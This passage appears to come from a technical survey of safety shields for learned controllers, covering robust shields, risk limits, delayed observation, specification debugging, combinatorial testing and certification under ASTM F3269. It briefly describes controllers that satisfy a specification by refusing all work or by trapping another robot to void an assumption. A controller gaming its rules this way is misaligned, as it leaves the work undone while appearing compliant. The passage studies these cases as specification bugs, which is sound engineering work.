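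A second error during recovery puts the shield into fail-safe mode permanently, which affects only how much the shield interferes. A crossing could then show two reds indefinitely without breaking a rule. The shield that Bloem and colleagues generated for the crossing cannot enter fail-safe mode, because its recovery lasts only one step. For other shields, they describe a small change that restarts the recovery period after a second error, but with that change the tool may fail to find a shield.

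The controller may also carry on as if the shield had not intervened. In another of their experiments, a shield stopped a faulty bus arbiter from starting a data transfer too early. The arbiter behaved as if the transfer had begun and waited for it to finish before starting another. The shield had enforced the rule against starting early, but no rule covered the time wasted by waiting.

### Wrong probabilities

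A shield with a risk threshold needs the probability of each outcome of each action, and engineers often have to estimate these probabilities from data. If a car brakes 100 times on a wet road and never skids, a standard 95% confidence interval for the skid probability runs from zero to about 3.6%. A shield that used the simplest estimate, zero, would not account for skidding at all.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such intervals. The method samples every action in every state, computes an interval for the probability of each outcome, and solves a game in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider than it would be on its own. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the engineers want 95% confidence that all the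 intervals are right, 100 braking trials without a skid give an upper limit of about 10% on the probability of a skid.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes, even though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the method could construct one. With little data, their agents earned less, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide for any robust shield to exist. The researchers measured safety over 15 episodes per run and averaged three runs, which is enough to reveal large failures but not small ones, so the proof is better evidence for the robust shields than the experiment.

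That proof leaves a 5% chance that some interval misses the true probability. It also assumes that the engineers know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Without one of these, they can't rule out an outcome that nobody has seen, however much data they collect. Because the samples came from a simulator, the simulator's errors would carry over to a shield built this way for a real car.

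### Limits on total risk

Even with exact probabilities, many shields limit the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fix has a drawback. In its five-state counterexample, wind carries a drone to one of two places with equal probability. In each place, the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The permitted crash probability is 50%.

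A drone that would take the shortcut in only one of the places respects the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to crash. The shield observes only one flight, which doesn't show what the drone would have done in the other place. If the shield permits both shortcuts, some drones exceed the limit, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a drone whose plan was acceptable. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a system in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. When the limit is 0%, a shield can do both, which is why the problem doesn't arise at the traffic lights.

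They also tested a widely used type of shield, which blocks an action that would raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. With this shield, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of 36 combinations of four models, three agents and three risk limits. In a power-management model with a 1% limit, the shield blocked nothing, and a greedy agent reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9%.

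Heck and colleagues' own shields first permit only the safest actions. They then add choices from the agent's recorded behaviour one at a time, keeping each only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. For the same greedy agent, this kept the risk at 1% and permitted 79.2% of its choices, compared with 77.1% under a shield that tolerates no risk. The benefit was larger for a delivery drone with a 20% risk limit, which was permitted 65.6% of its choices, compared with 20.7% under a shield that tolerates no risk.

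The order in which choices are added matters, because an early addition may use up allowed risk that a more useful choice needs. A shield that adds choices during operation must also wait until an episode ends to update. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step can let an agent exceed the risk limit, even if each version of the shield is safe on its own.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their shield enforces the limit and still allows every safe behavior. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because their shield also requires the agent to divide its remaining permitted risk among the possible next states before each move. The drone would have to assign its whole allowance to one of the two places, or split it between them, before the wind blew. The shield would then have the information about the other place that it otherwise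 lacks. Heck and colleagues don't require the agent to commit in advance, but they assume that the engineers know the model exactly.

### Partial and delayed observation

The proof of safety also assumes that the shield can determine the current state. Suppose a drone's sensors show only that it is in one of two cells. In one cell the only safe move is north, and in the other it is east. Both cells belong to the winning region, yet no move is safe in both. The shield must therefore track every cell the drone might be in and steer it away from ambiguous positions like this one.

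*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes planning with partial observation as hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Tools can still compute cautious shields, which may block some safe actions, and researchers have built these for non-trivial examples. With partial observation, the guarantee depends on a model of the sensors as well as of the world. If an observation can occur in a state that the model doesn't associate with it, the shield may permit a move that is unsafe there.

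Delay causes a similar uncertainty, because the shield receives only past states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields that allow for this and were tested in the driving simulator CARLA. The method assumes a maximum delay, measured in steps. The shield stores the actions chosen since the last state it observed, computes every state that could have followed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. To limit the computation, the algorithm solves the game for increasing delays and discards any state that is already unsafe at a shorter one.

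In one test, a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction during each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian could be 3 metres from the last observed position, so the car had to brake earlier. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with that delay. In another test, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The shield prevented a collision in every scenario the researchers tried, though it often braked for dangers that never arose.

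These shields still depend on the assumed maximum delay. If a congested network delays an observation by four steps and the engineers allowed for three, the theorem no longer applies. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the *controllability* of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. Engineers could compare that number with measured delays to see how much margin they have in each state.

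The junction test also shows how easily a formal definition can depart from its purpose. The published formula defines a collision as both cars being the same distance from the crossing. Taken literally, it forbids two cars from both being 60 metres away on different roads, but allows one car to be at the crossing while the other is 2 metres short of it. The definition may have been good enough for the experiment, but most cars are longer than 2 metres, so a shield could satisfy it and still let two real cars touch.

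### Continuous motion on a grid

Cano Córdoba and colleagues represented distance in steps of 2 metres and speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for two cars. Real cars move continuously, so the model has to round. A car that is 50 metres from the junction, travelling at 13 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, will be 43.75 metres away after half a second. If the model rounds this to 44, it places the car a quarter of a metre further from danger than it is, and such errors can add up.

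Rounding towards danger at every step helps, but the car's starting position within its cell is also uncertain. A car in the 50-metre cell could be anywhere between 49 and 51 metres away. After the same half-second, it could be between 42.75 and 44.75 metres away, which overlaps the 42-metre and 44-metre cells. A sound model therefore has to include both cells as possible next states. Coarser grids add more such possibilities, so the shield must brake earlier or may not exist at all.

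Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to be safe, but in the pedestrian tests the game still occasionally reached states where the shield permitted no action. The theorem rules this out for a system that starts in the winning region and follows the model, so the simulator must have done something that the model excluded. The researchers attribute these cases to discretisation errors. No safety violation followed, but an empty list of safe actions is evidence against the model. Simulating the shielded agent can expose such mismatches if the simulator doesn't share the model's mistakes.

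### Debugging the specification

Software can do much of the work of finding errors in rules and models, but each method leaves some decisions to people.

| Method | What the software does | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability check | Reports whether any design can satisfy the rules | Which rule to relax, or whether a new assumption is realistic |
| Specification report | Lists properties that follow from the rules | Which of them are surprising, and what to change |
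| Assumptions and assertions | Proves each assertion or finds a counterexample | Which assertions to write, and whether the assumptions hold |
| Runtime model check | Compares each observed step with the model | How much error to tolerate, and what to do after a mismatch |

A specification is *realizable* if some design can satisfy it. Synthesis tools check this before they return a shield, so the check requires no extra work. It cannot find a missing rule, however, because removing a rule can only make a specification easier to satisfy.

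A failed check needs a careful response. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give the example of an arbiter that must eventually grant every request but may not grant any while an access signal is off. No design can do this if the signal stays off forever. The engineers could relax the rule so that requests wait for the signal, or assume that the signal always comes back on. Several methods generate such assumptions automatically, adding them until a design exists. This could be dangerous for a shield, because the assumptions may be false. For example, assuming that the wind never blows towards buildings would make many drone problems solvable, and only someone who knows the site can reject that assumption.

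Other tools look for errors in specifications that are already realizable. The method in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) generates a report on a specification for engineers to compare with their expectations. It was developed for complete controllers, whose rules can also require that something eventually happens. In one example, a delivery robot had to avoid an obstacle and visit a target area whenever it received a job. It could receive a job only after signalling that it was ready. The engineers expected the robot to tolerate one faulty movement, but the report listed five. The specification had never required the robot to be ready, so a controller could satisfy it by refusing all work. Adding the missing rule reduced the number to one.

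Another check looks for designs that satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Ehlers and Raman describe two robots sharing a workspace, where the specification assumes that the second robot will eventually move out of the way. From some positions, the first robot can trap the second in a corner, which breaks the assumption and frees the first robot from its obligations. To find such positions, the tool adds an impossible goal to the first robot's requirements. If the robot can still satisfy the specification from a given position, it must be able to force the environment to break an assumption from there.

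Engineers can also remove an assumption and check whether the specification remains realizable. Without the limit on the water tank's inflow, no shield would exist, so that limit deserves monitoring. If the specification remains realizable without an assumption, they can leave it out, and the guarantee then depends on fewer assumptions.

At the crossing, a report could list every change of lights that the rules allow when no emergency vehicle is near. Rules 1 and 2 allow three combinations of lights, which gives nine possible steps, counting those that leave the lights unchanged. Two of the nine switch green directly from one road to the other. A program can print the list quickly, but a person has to recognise that those two steps are dangerous. Ehlers and Raman likewise leave most corrections to the designer, and acknowledge that their tool cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of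 what the system is for.

### Assumptions and assertions in Lola

Dauer and colleagues added two keywords to the monitoring language Lola that let engineers write down what they expect of a specification and have a solver check it. An *assume* line states a fact about the inputs, such as a maximum speed. An *assert* line states a property the outputs should have whenever the assumptions hold. The solver proves the assertion by induction over time or returns a counterexample.

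Researchers used a solver to check ten specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The specifications had passed tests with flight logs and simulations, and the people who wrote them considered them correct. The solver found errors in four, including wrong default values, a possible division by zero and a missing condition. In a fifth, it showed that two outputs meant to choose between a pair of sensors could both be true in a tie.

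A simple assertion exposed a mistake in a fuel monitor. The monitor was meant to warn the operator when the remaining fuel dropped below 50%, 25% and 10%. The engineers asserted that each warning, once active, stays active. The solver found a counterexample because the formula computed the fuel already used instead of the fuel left. With a full tank it gave 0%, which set off all three warnings, and they switched off one by one as the tank emptied.

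This check depends on people thinking of the right assertions and on their assumptions being true. In Dauer and colleagues' drone example, the monitor can open a parachute if the drone leaves its permitted area above 100 metres, or order the drone to abort a landing and climb. The solver proves that the monitor never does both at once, assuming that the drone never leaves the area while landing. If a gust pushes the drone out of the area during an approach at 150 metres, the monitor could trigger both. Like an invariant check, this check can also reject a correct specification.

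Writing assumptions down is useful even before the solver runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues traced the division by zero in their flight-phase monitor to an unstated assumption that one input would never be zero. Dauer and colleagues suggest having one person write the specification and another write the assertions, which would make the check more independent.

### Checking the model while the system runs

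Some assumptions can only be checked during operation. Dauer and colleagues translate each Lola assumption into a stream that starts a counter when the assumption fails. While the counter is above zero, the monitor checks the assertions that the failure could affect. This takes less computation than checking every assertion all the time.

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex applies a similar idea to physical systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It starts from a verified model, derives a condition on successive measurements, and proves that the model allows any step that satisfies the condition. If a step fails the condition, the system can switch to a fallback action.

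For the water tank, such a condition follows directly from the model's limits on inflow and outflow. If the valve is open, x is the level now and y is the level a second later, the model requires

0 ≤ y − x ≤ 2

A rise of 5 litres fails this test. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts this kind of observation as a win for the shield, so a runtime check would raise an alarm just when the shield's guarantee stops applying.

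But the alarm may come too late. Suppose a new pipe delivers 5 litres per second, and the valve opens at 93 litres while nothing is flowing out. After one second the level is 98 litres and the check raises the alarm. The valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the tank overflows during the first of them. A smaller change may go unnoticed for a while, because a pipe that delivers 3 litres per second looks normal whenever a litre flows out at the same time. To make the check useful, engineers would have to build in a safety margin large enough for the fallback to work after the first alarm, and decide whether an alarm justifies closing the valve early.

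Probabilities are harder to check because a single event rarely refutes them. If the model puts the chance of a skid at 1%, one skid doesn't show that the model is wrong. Three skids in 20 attempts would be good reason to doubt it, since at 1% that would happen only about once in a thousand such series, but the car would already have skidded three times. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies taking the car off the road.

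## Combinatorial and coverage-driven testing of a shield

A proof about a shield's design rests on assumptions about the finished system's sensors, wires and timing. Testing runs the built module with its real connections, so it can expose faults in any of these. For example, an installer at the crossing might swap the two wires from the shield to the lamps. A model checker that analyzes only the circuit cannot detect the mistake, but a tester who requests green for the highway will see the farm road turn green.

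But the tester has to know which lights to expect. The three rules treat both roads alike, so a test that checked only the rules would still pass after the swap. Testers call the source of expected results an *oracle*. A proved design is a good oracle for a shield, because the tester can compare the module's output with the design's at every step. Similarly, in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun used a model checker to generate the expected results for tests of a module from TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions.

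### Counting combinations

Many faults appear whenever a few inputs have particular values, whatever the other inputs are. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a program that fails if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. One test that meets both conditions can find this fault, so a tester doesn't need to try every combination of inputs.

*Combinatorial testing* aims to include all such small combinations. Each thing that testers vary is called a *factor*. The *t-way coverage* of a test set is the share of all possible t-factor value combinations that appear in it. In *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, Kuhn (2024) measures the 2-way coverage of the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111, where the digits are the values of four binary factors, a, b, c and d. There are six ways to choose two factors, each with four possible value combinations, which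 makes 24 pairs.

| Factors | Pairs in the tests | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| a and c | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| a and d | 00, 01, 11 | 10 |
| b and c | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| b and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| c and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |

The tests contain 19 of the 24 pairs, so their 2-way coverage is 79%. Two more tests, 1100 and 1010, would supply the five missing pairs.

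A test set with 100% t-way coverage is a *covering array*. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) defines a covering array as a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If every factor has v possible values, every set of t columns must contain each of the vᵗ possible combinations of values in at least one row.

A covering array therefore needs at least vᵗ tests, but it can be far smaller than an exhaustive test set because each test contains many combinations. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* shows an array of 13 tests that covers every 3-way combination of ten binary factors, compared with 1,024 tests for exhaustive testing. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that about 20,000 tests could cover all 4-way combinations of 20 factors with ten values each,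 while exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰.

### Two faults at the crossing

The shield for the first two traffic-light rules has only three factors: the emergency signal p and the requested lights h and f. Four tests can cover every pair of values. They can be either the four with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110, in the order p, h, f) or the four with an odd number (111, 100, 010 and 001).

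Suppose the built shield might have one of two faults. Fault A leaves "not h" out of the formula for the farm road light, so that

f' = (not p) and f

Fault B keeps the highway light green when all three inputs are 1, so that

h' = h and ((not p) or f)

| Test (p, h, f) | Array | Correct lights (h', f') | Lights with fault A | Lights with fault B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | 00 | 00 | 00 |
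| 001 | odd | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 010 | odd | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 011 | even | 10 | **11** | 10 |
| 100 | odd | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 101 | even | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 110 | even | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 111 | odd | 00 | 00 | **10** |

Fault A turns two lights green at once, but only in test 011. Fault B leaves the highway green while an emergency vehicle approaches, but only in test 111. The even array therefore exposes only fault A and the odd array only fault B, even though both have complete 2-way coverage. Running all eight tests exposes both faults.

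Pairwise testing does guarantee finding any fault that depends on only two factors. For instance, if the formula for the highway light lost its "not p", the light would be wrong whenever p and h were both 1, whatever f was. Every pairwise array contains a test with those two values, which is 110 in the even array and 111 in the odd array.

Combinations can also help locate a fault. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, describes looking for combinations that appear in failing tests but in no passing test. When the even array exposes fault A, all three pairs of values in the failing test 011 are absent from the passing tests, so the engineer can't tell which combination triggers the fault. With all eight tests, each of those pairs also appears in a passing test, which leaves the full combination 011 as the trigger.

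### Shields with memory

The shield for all three rules has 5 latches and 3 inputs, so it has at most 2⁵ × 2³ = 256 combinations of stored state and input. A tester who can set the latches directly can try them all.

Each extra latch or input bit doubles the number of cases. The size at which testers have to start sampling depends mainly on how fast they can run tests, and the speeds in this table are only illustrative.

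| Test set-up | Tests per second | Tests in a day | Latches plus input bits that a day can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with real equipment | 0.1 | 8,640 | 13 |
| Slow simulator | 1 | 86,400 | 16 |
| The bare circuit | 1,000,000 | 86 billion | 36 |

The crossing has 8 bits, so a day is enough in all three set-ups. The largest shields that Bloem and colleagues generated for common specification patterns have 18 latches. One of these also reads three signals, which makes 21 bits and about two million cases. Testing every case would take two seconds at the highest speed and 24 days at one test per second. The number of cases doesn't depend on the number of gates, which is 134 in one 18-latch shield and 13,140 in another.

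Often the tester can't set the latches and has to bring the shield into each state through its ordinary inputs, so the order of those inputs matters. Suppose a fault lets the controller switch green directly from the highway to the farm road. To expose it, the tester must turn the highway light green and then request 001 in the next step. Trying all eight requests in counting order, from 000 to 111, does not do this, because 010 is followed by 011, not 001.

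Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, give a similar example from a file system. A failure occurs when one write fills the file and the next write continues from the end. Six tests that cover every pair of values miss the failure in their original order, but swapping the third and fourth tests exposes it.

They also prove that to cover s combinations of t values in every order, a test set must contain s covering arrays of strength t, one after another. Four binary factors have 24 possible pairs of values, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 ordered sequences of two pairs. Two six-test arrays run in succession cover all of them.

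Other events may occur between the events whose order is being tested. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* explains that this is often good enough, since failure reports usually show that one event had to happen some time before another, not immediately before it. The method suits checking what happens when a shield's sensors and actuators connect in different orders. Six devices can connect in 720 orders, but ten tests cover every possible order of any three of them.

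Rule 3 differs because it forbids a direct switch. Running the eight requests in counting order twice would meet the theorem's condition, since each pass is a covering array for all three factors. Request 001 would eventually follow 010, but only after several steps with both lights red, so the fault would go undetected.

One remedy is to cover every run of three consecutive requests. There are 8³ = 512 such runs, and because they can overlap, a sequence of 514 steps can contain them all. Runs of two are not enough, because if the farm road is green when the tester requests 010, the shield shows two reds, which makes a request for 001 in the next step legal. With three requests, the tester can start with 000, so that the highway light turns green before the illegal switch.

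The design allows a shorter test because the shield behaves as if it had only three states, one for each safe combination of lights. Starting with the highway green, a 35-step sequence can try all eight requests in all three states. Most requests turn both lights red, so the tester uses 13 of those steps to turn one of the lights green, and several of these steps are repetitions.

The shorter sequence relies on the built circuit having the same states as the design. A faulty circuit might enter a latch pattern that the design never reaches and still behave correctly until much later. Directly testing all 256 cases also covers such patterns.

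### How many factors real failures involve

Testers who cannot try every combination need to decide how large t should be. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed evidence on how many conditions had to occur together to cause real software failures.

| Software | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws; the most complex involved four conditions |
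| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug databases | More than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions; none needed more than six |
| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe | Tests of all pairs | The tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |

They also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. None of the failures they reviewed, in that system or elsewhere, involved more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports. NIST therefore recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations for strong assurance, but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

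These figures may not hold for a shield. The medical data leave out 233 of the 342 software-related recalls because the reports did not give enough information. Failures with complicated causes may be harder to describe, and so more likely to be left out. Any such collection also omits faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Faults that are easy to trigger tend to disappear first. Kuhn notes that as software gets more testing or more users, fewer of the remaining failures depend on a single factor. If a model checker has already examined a shield's design and a mature tool produced its code, the remaining faults may be unusually hard to trigger.

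The logic of a shield can also create faults that depend on many factors. Suppose a formula permits a command only if eight conditions hold, and a bug removes one of them. The shield wrongly permits the command only when the missing condition is false and the other seven are true. Only an 8-way array is sure to contain that case. Fault A at the crossing removes one of three conditions, so it requires a 3-way test. Engineers who can read the formulas could therefore choose t to match the longest list of conditions, instead of relying on the limit of six seen in other software.

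Testers must also divide continuous quantities into ranges and try a few values from each. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out that this assumes the software treats all values within a range alike. For example, if the water tank's limit is 93 litres but the shield's code wrongly uses 95, tests at 50 and 97 litres, one in each range, would both pass. A test at 94 would expose the error. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, which describes most shields.

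In 2023, Kuhn still listed it as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems involve so few factors. No published study appears to have applied covering arrays to a synthesised shield.

The nearest evidence comes from driving systems. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* quotes a comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa (2023) in which 3-way combinatorial testing found every type of fault sought. Random testing and a method that searches for dangerous scenarios could also expose faulty behaviour, but did not find every type of fault in all experiments. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) suggests using covering arrays together with random testing, since a covering array includes every combination of values for any t factors, but a fault may need more than t. The paper's tool uses covering arrays for discrete choices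 and searches continuous quantities for values that break a requirement.

### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers face a similar problem, because a chip has far too many states and input sequences to test by hand. Their usual answer, *coverage-driven verification*, combines three things:

- **Constrained random inputs.** A program generates long input sequences at random, within limits and with probabilities that the engineers choose.
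- **Assertions.** Small checks run alongside the design and report any step that breaks a stated property.
- **Functional coverage.** A counter records which planned situations, named in advance by engineers, the tests have exercised.

For the crossing, the engineers could turn the three rules into assertions and add another that reports any change to a legal request. Their list of planned situations might have 24 entries, one for each of the eight requests in each of the three states. After each run, they would look for entries with a count of zero, then change the probabilities or write a test for a specific case.

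The probabilities affect coverage even in a system this small. If all eight requests are equally likely at each step, a particular request arrives while the highway is green about once in 72 steps. Suppose the tester makes emergencies more realistic by setting p = 1 in only 1% of steps. The controller then requests two greens while the highway is green and an emergency vehicle appears only about once in 2,000 steps. A short run would probably miss this case, but the functional coverage count would show the gap, and the engineers could then make emergencies more frequent.

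Testing a shield requires both coverage and assertions. A run that visits all 24 situations reveals nothing if no assertion checks the lights, and an assertion may hold throughout only because the tests never reached the fault. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker likewise note that an assertion in software can expose a bug only if the inputs arrive in an order that leads to it.

Functional coverage lets engineers list sequences of events as well as combinations, such as an emergency that begins one step after the farm road turns green. But a full score only means that the tests have exercised everything on the list. If the engineers never thought of a direct switch from one road to the other, the list may omit it, just as the specification may omit rule 3. A t-way measure depends less on what engineers think of, because a program can generate every combination once people have chosen the factors and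 values. The two measures work well together, for example if the engineers add the shield's current state to the list of factors.

### The MC/DC criterion used in aviation

For the most safety-critical aviation software, engineers measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code itself. The standard measure is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A decision is a logical expression, such as the formula for f', and its conditions are the individual parts, such as "not p". According to NIST, the tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision and each condition, and show that each condition can independently affect the decision's outcome.

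Four tests show that each condition in the correct formula, f' = (not p) and (not h) and f, can change the result on its own. With values in the order p, h, f, test 001 gives a green light. Changing p gives 101, changing h gives 011 and changing f gives 000, and each change turns the light red. For n conditions joined by "and", n + 1 tests are enough, so each added condition requires only one more test.

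However, testers apply MC/DC to the code they have, which may contain the fault. With fault A, the formula for f' no longer includes h, so MC/DC doesn't require a test showing that h affects f'. Tests 001, 010 and 111 then satisfy MC/DC for both formulas without exposing the fault. MC/DC does expose fault B, which adds f to the formula for h'. To show that f independently affects h', the tester must compare 110 with 111, and test 111 exposes the fault.

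| Test set | Exposes fault A? | Exposes fault B? |
|---|---|---|
| Even pairwise array | Yes | No |
| Odd pairwise array | No | Yes |
| Any set that satisfies MC/DC on the faulty code | Not necessarily | Yes |
| All eight inputs | Yes | Yes |

MC/DC is therefore good at exposing extra logic but can fail to reveal missing logic. NIST says that achieving MC/DC typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget.

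NIST's main objection to using MC/DC for autonomous systems is that a neural network's behaviour depends on what it learned from data, not on decisions written in its code. A shield can avoid this problem because it is often ordinary logic, even when the controller it guards is a neural network. But many shields are tables, and for a table, coverage of the inputs is much more informative than coverage of the code. The program for the water tank might need only a few lines to look up a permitted valve setting. A handful of tests could achieve full MC/DC on those lines while leaving most of the table's 600 states untried, so they would probably miss a single wrong entry.

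The two kinds of coverage do have a mathematical connection. A *branch* is one of the paths a program can take after a decision. Kuhn gives a condition under which tests are certain to take every branch:

M + B > 1

M is the share of t-way combinations that the tests contain. B is the smallest share of combinations that triggers any branch. In NIST's example with four factors, the tests miss five of the 24 pairs, so if any of six pairs is enough to trigger a branch, the tests must contain at least one of those six. Branch coverage is a weaker standard than MC/DC, and taking a branch does not prove that its result is correct.

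### Testing a highway shield with ProB

Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel first reported an experiment in which testers ran a shield together with the agent it guards in *Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Safety Shields with ProB* (2024). They wrote the shield by hand in B, a formal specification language, so it was not correct by construction. ProB is a tool that can run and check B specifications. Vu also includes the experiment in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (2025).

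The agent drives a car on a simulated three-lane highway. Once per second it can speed up, slow down, change lanes in either direction or do nothing. ProB receives the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars and works out which actions the shield permits. The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest predicted reward. The shield uses fixed distances, so it blocks speeding up, for example, if the car ahead is less than 40 metres away.

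The specification also describes what each action should do. For instance, after the agent chooses to speed up, ProB checks that the car has not slowed down by more than a small tolerance. This tests the environment model as well as the shield.

The researchers trained one agent with the simulator's default rewards and another with a larger penalty for crashing. They ran each agent 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it, for up to a minute per run. For the default agent, the shield raised the share of runs without a crash from 45.4% to 91.8%. For the more cautious agent, it raised the share from 78.5% to 97.4%. The default agent drove more slowly on average with the shield but covered more distance, 1,213 metres instead of 876, because fewer runs ended early in a crash.

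The remaining crashes revealed a problem with the set-up. In almost all the crashes involving the cautious agent, the car was already at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second and approaching an even slower car. The agent chose to slow down, as the shield was designed to ensure, but the simulated car could not. A proof that assumed the car could always brake would not have exposed this limit. In one run, two cars in opposite outer lanes moved into the middle lane at the same time.

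Testers can also replay a crash to find out whether the shield would have prevented it. In one run recorded without the shield, the agent changed lanes and ran into the car ahead. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the shield on, it blocked the lane change.

In a follow-up, Vu trained new agents that could choose speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, and compared the original shield with a newer one by Leuschel. Leuschel's shield calculates a safe distance from both cars' speeds, the reaction time and the available braking, using a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second behind another at 20, with a reaction time of one second and acceleration and braking limits of 5 metres per second squared. The formula gives a safe distance of 77.5 metres, nearly twice the original shield's fixed distance for speeding up.

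Vu also trained an adversarial agent, which earned rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and crashing.

| Shield in the follow-up | Crash-free runs, adversarial agent | Crash-free runs, agent with default rewards | Crash-free runs, agent with larger crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Fixed distances | 23.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RSS | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two shields performed almost equally well with the ordinary agents but very differently with the adversarial agent, which kept creating situations that the ordinary agents mostly avoided. A shield is supposed to work with any controller, so testing it only with a competent one can greatly overstate its quality. Most of the adversarial agent's remaining crashes under the RSS shield happened at top speed, apparently because the car's view ahead was too short for it to brake in time.

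A shield with a perfect score could still be dangerous. If 1,000 runs produce no crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a crash is about 0.3% per run. Each run lasted a minute, so the results are compatible with a crash every five and a half hours of driving.

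## How evidence is assembled for a deployed shield

Developers have to combine several kinds of evidence into a safety case for a shield. An aviation authority would not approve the shield based only on a thousand crash-free simulator runs or a proof about the algorithm that generated it. Aviation has detailed rules for combining evidence, and these are directly relevant to whether a correct-by-construction shield needs its own verification.

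### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, is a standard for aircraft containing software that nobody can assure by the usual methods, such as a neural network. It calls such software a *complex function*. Designers surround the complex function with four components that they can assure:

- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees.
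- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- A switch passes on commands from the source that the monitor selects.
- A recovery function is a backup that keeps the aircraft safe.

The monitor, switch and backup together act as a shield. The shields described so far usually replace single commands, but an F3269 backup takes over until the monitor detects that the complex function is behaving acceptably again.

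Designers must set two limits. The *predefined bounds* separate safe states from unsafe ones, and any breach counts as a failure of the whole protective system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds so that the backup can act before a breach occurs. For the water tank, the upper bound would be 99 litres, and the trigger threshold would be 93 litres, above which the valve may not open.

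The monitor must detect behaviour that indicates the system will leave its safe state, and act before it does. It must select exactly one source of commands at any time and, if there are several backups, follow a set order of priority. The switch may take instructions only from the monitor and must always pass on commands from exactly one source. The backup may use only checked data, must have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and must keep the system within the bounds. Designers must also prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and detect and handle failures of the protective components.

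F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A proof about a winning region doesn't cover delays that the model omits. If the tank's valve takes half a second to close after the command, up to 1 more litre flows in, so the threshold has to fall from 93 litres to 92.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If Rᵢ is the set of conditions in which backup i can keep the system safe, and Mⱼ is the set in which monitor j can detect misbehaviour, then

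coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

If a drone's only backup can land in winds of up to 10 metres per second and its only monitor needs a satellite signal, the drone may fly only where it has a signal and the wind is no stronger than that. With several backups, combining the limits in this way is not quite enough, because the monitor must also choose the right backup. For example, one may work only over land and another only over water.

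In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard, which they helped draft. The protective components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a faulty neural autopilot could cause a catastrophe, the monitor, switch and backup all need the highest level. Developers can then improve the autopilot after certification with less need to repeat the approval process.

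F3269 lets the designer choose the verification methods, and it does not cover the integration of software with hardware. Developers usually follow an older set of rules for the software itself.

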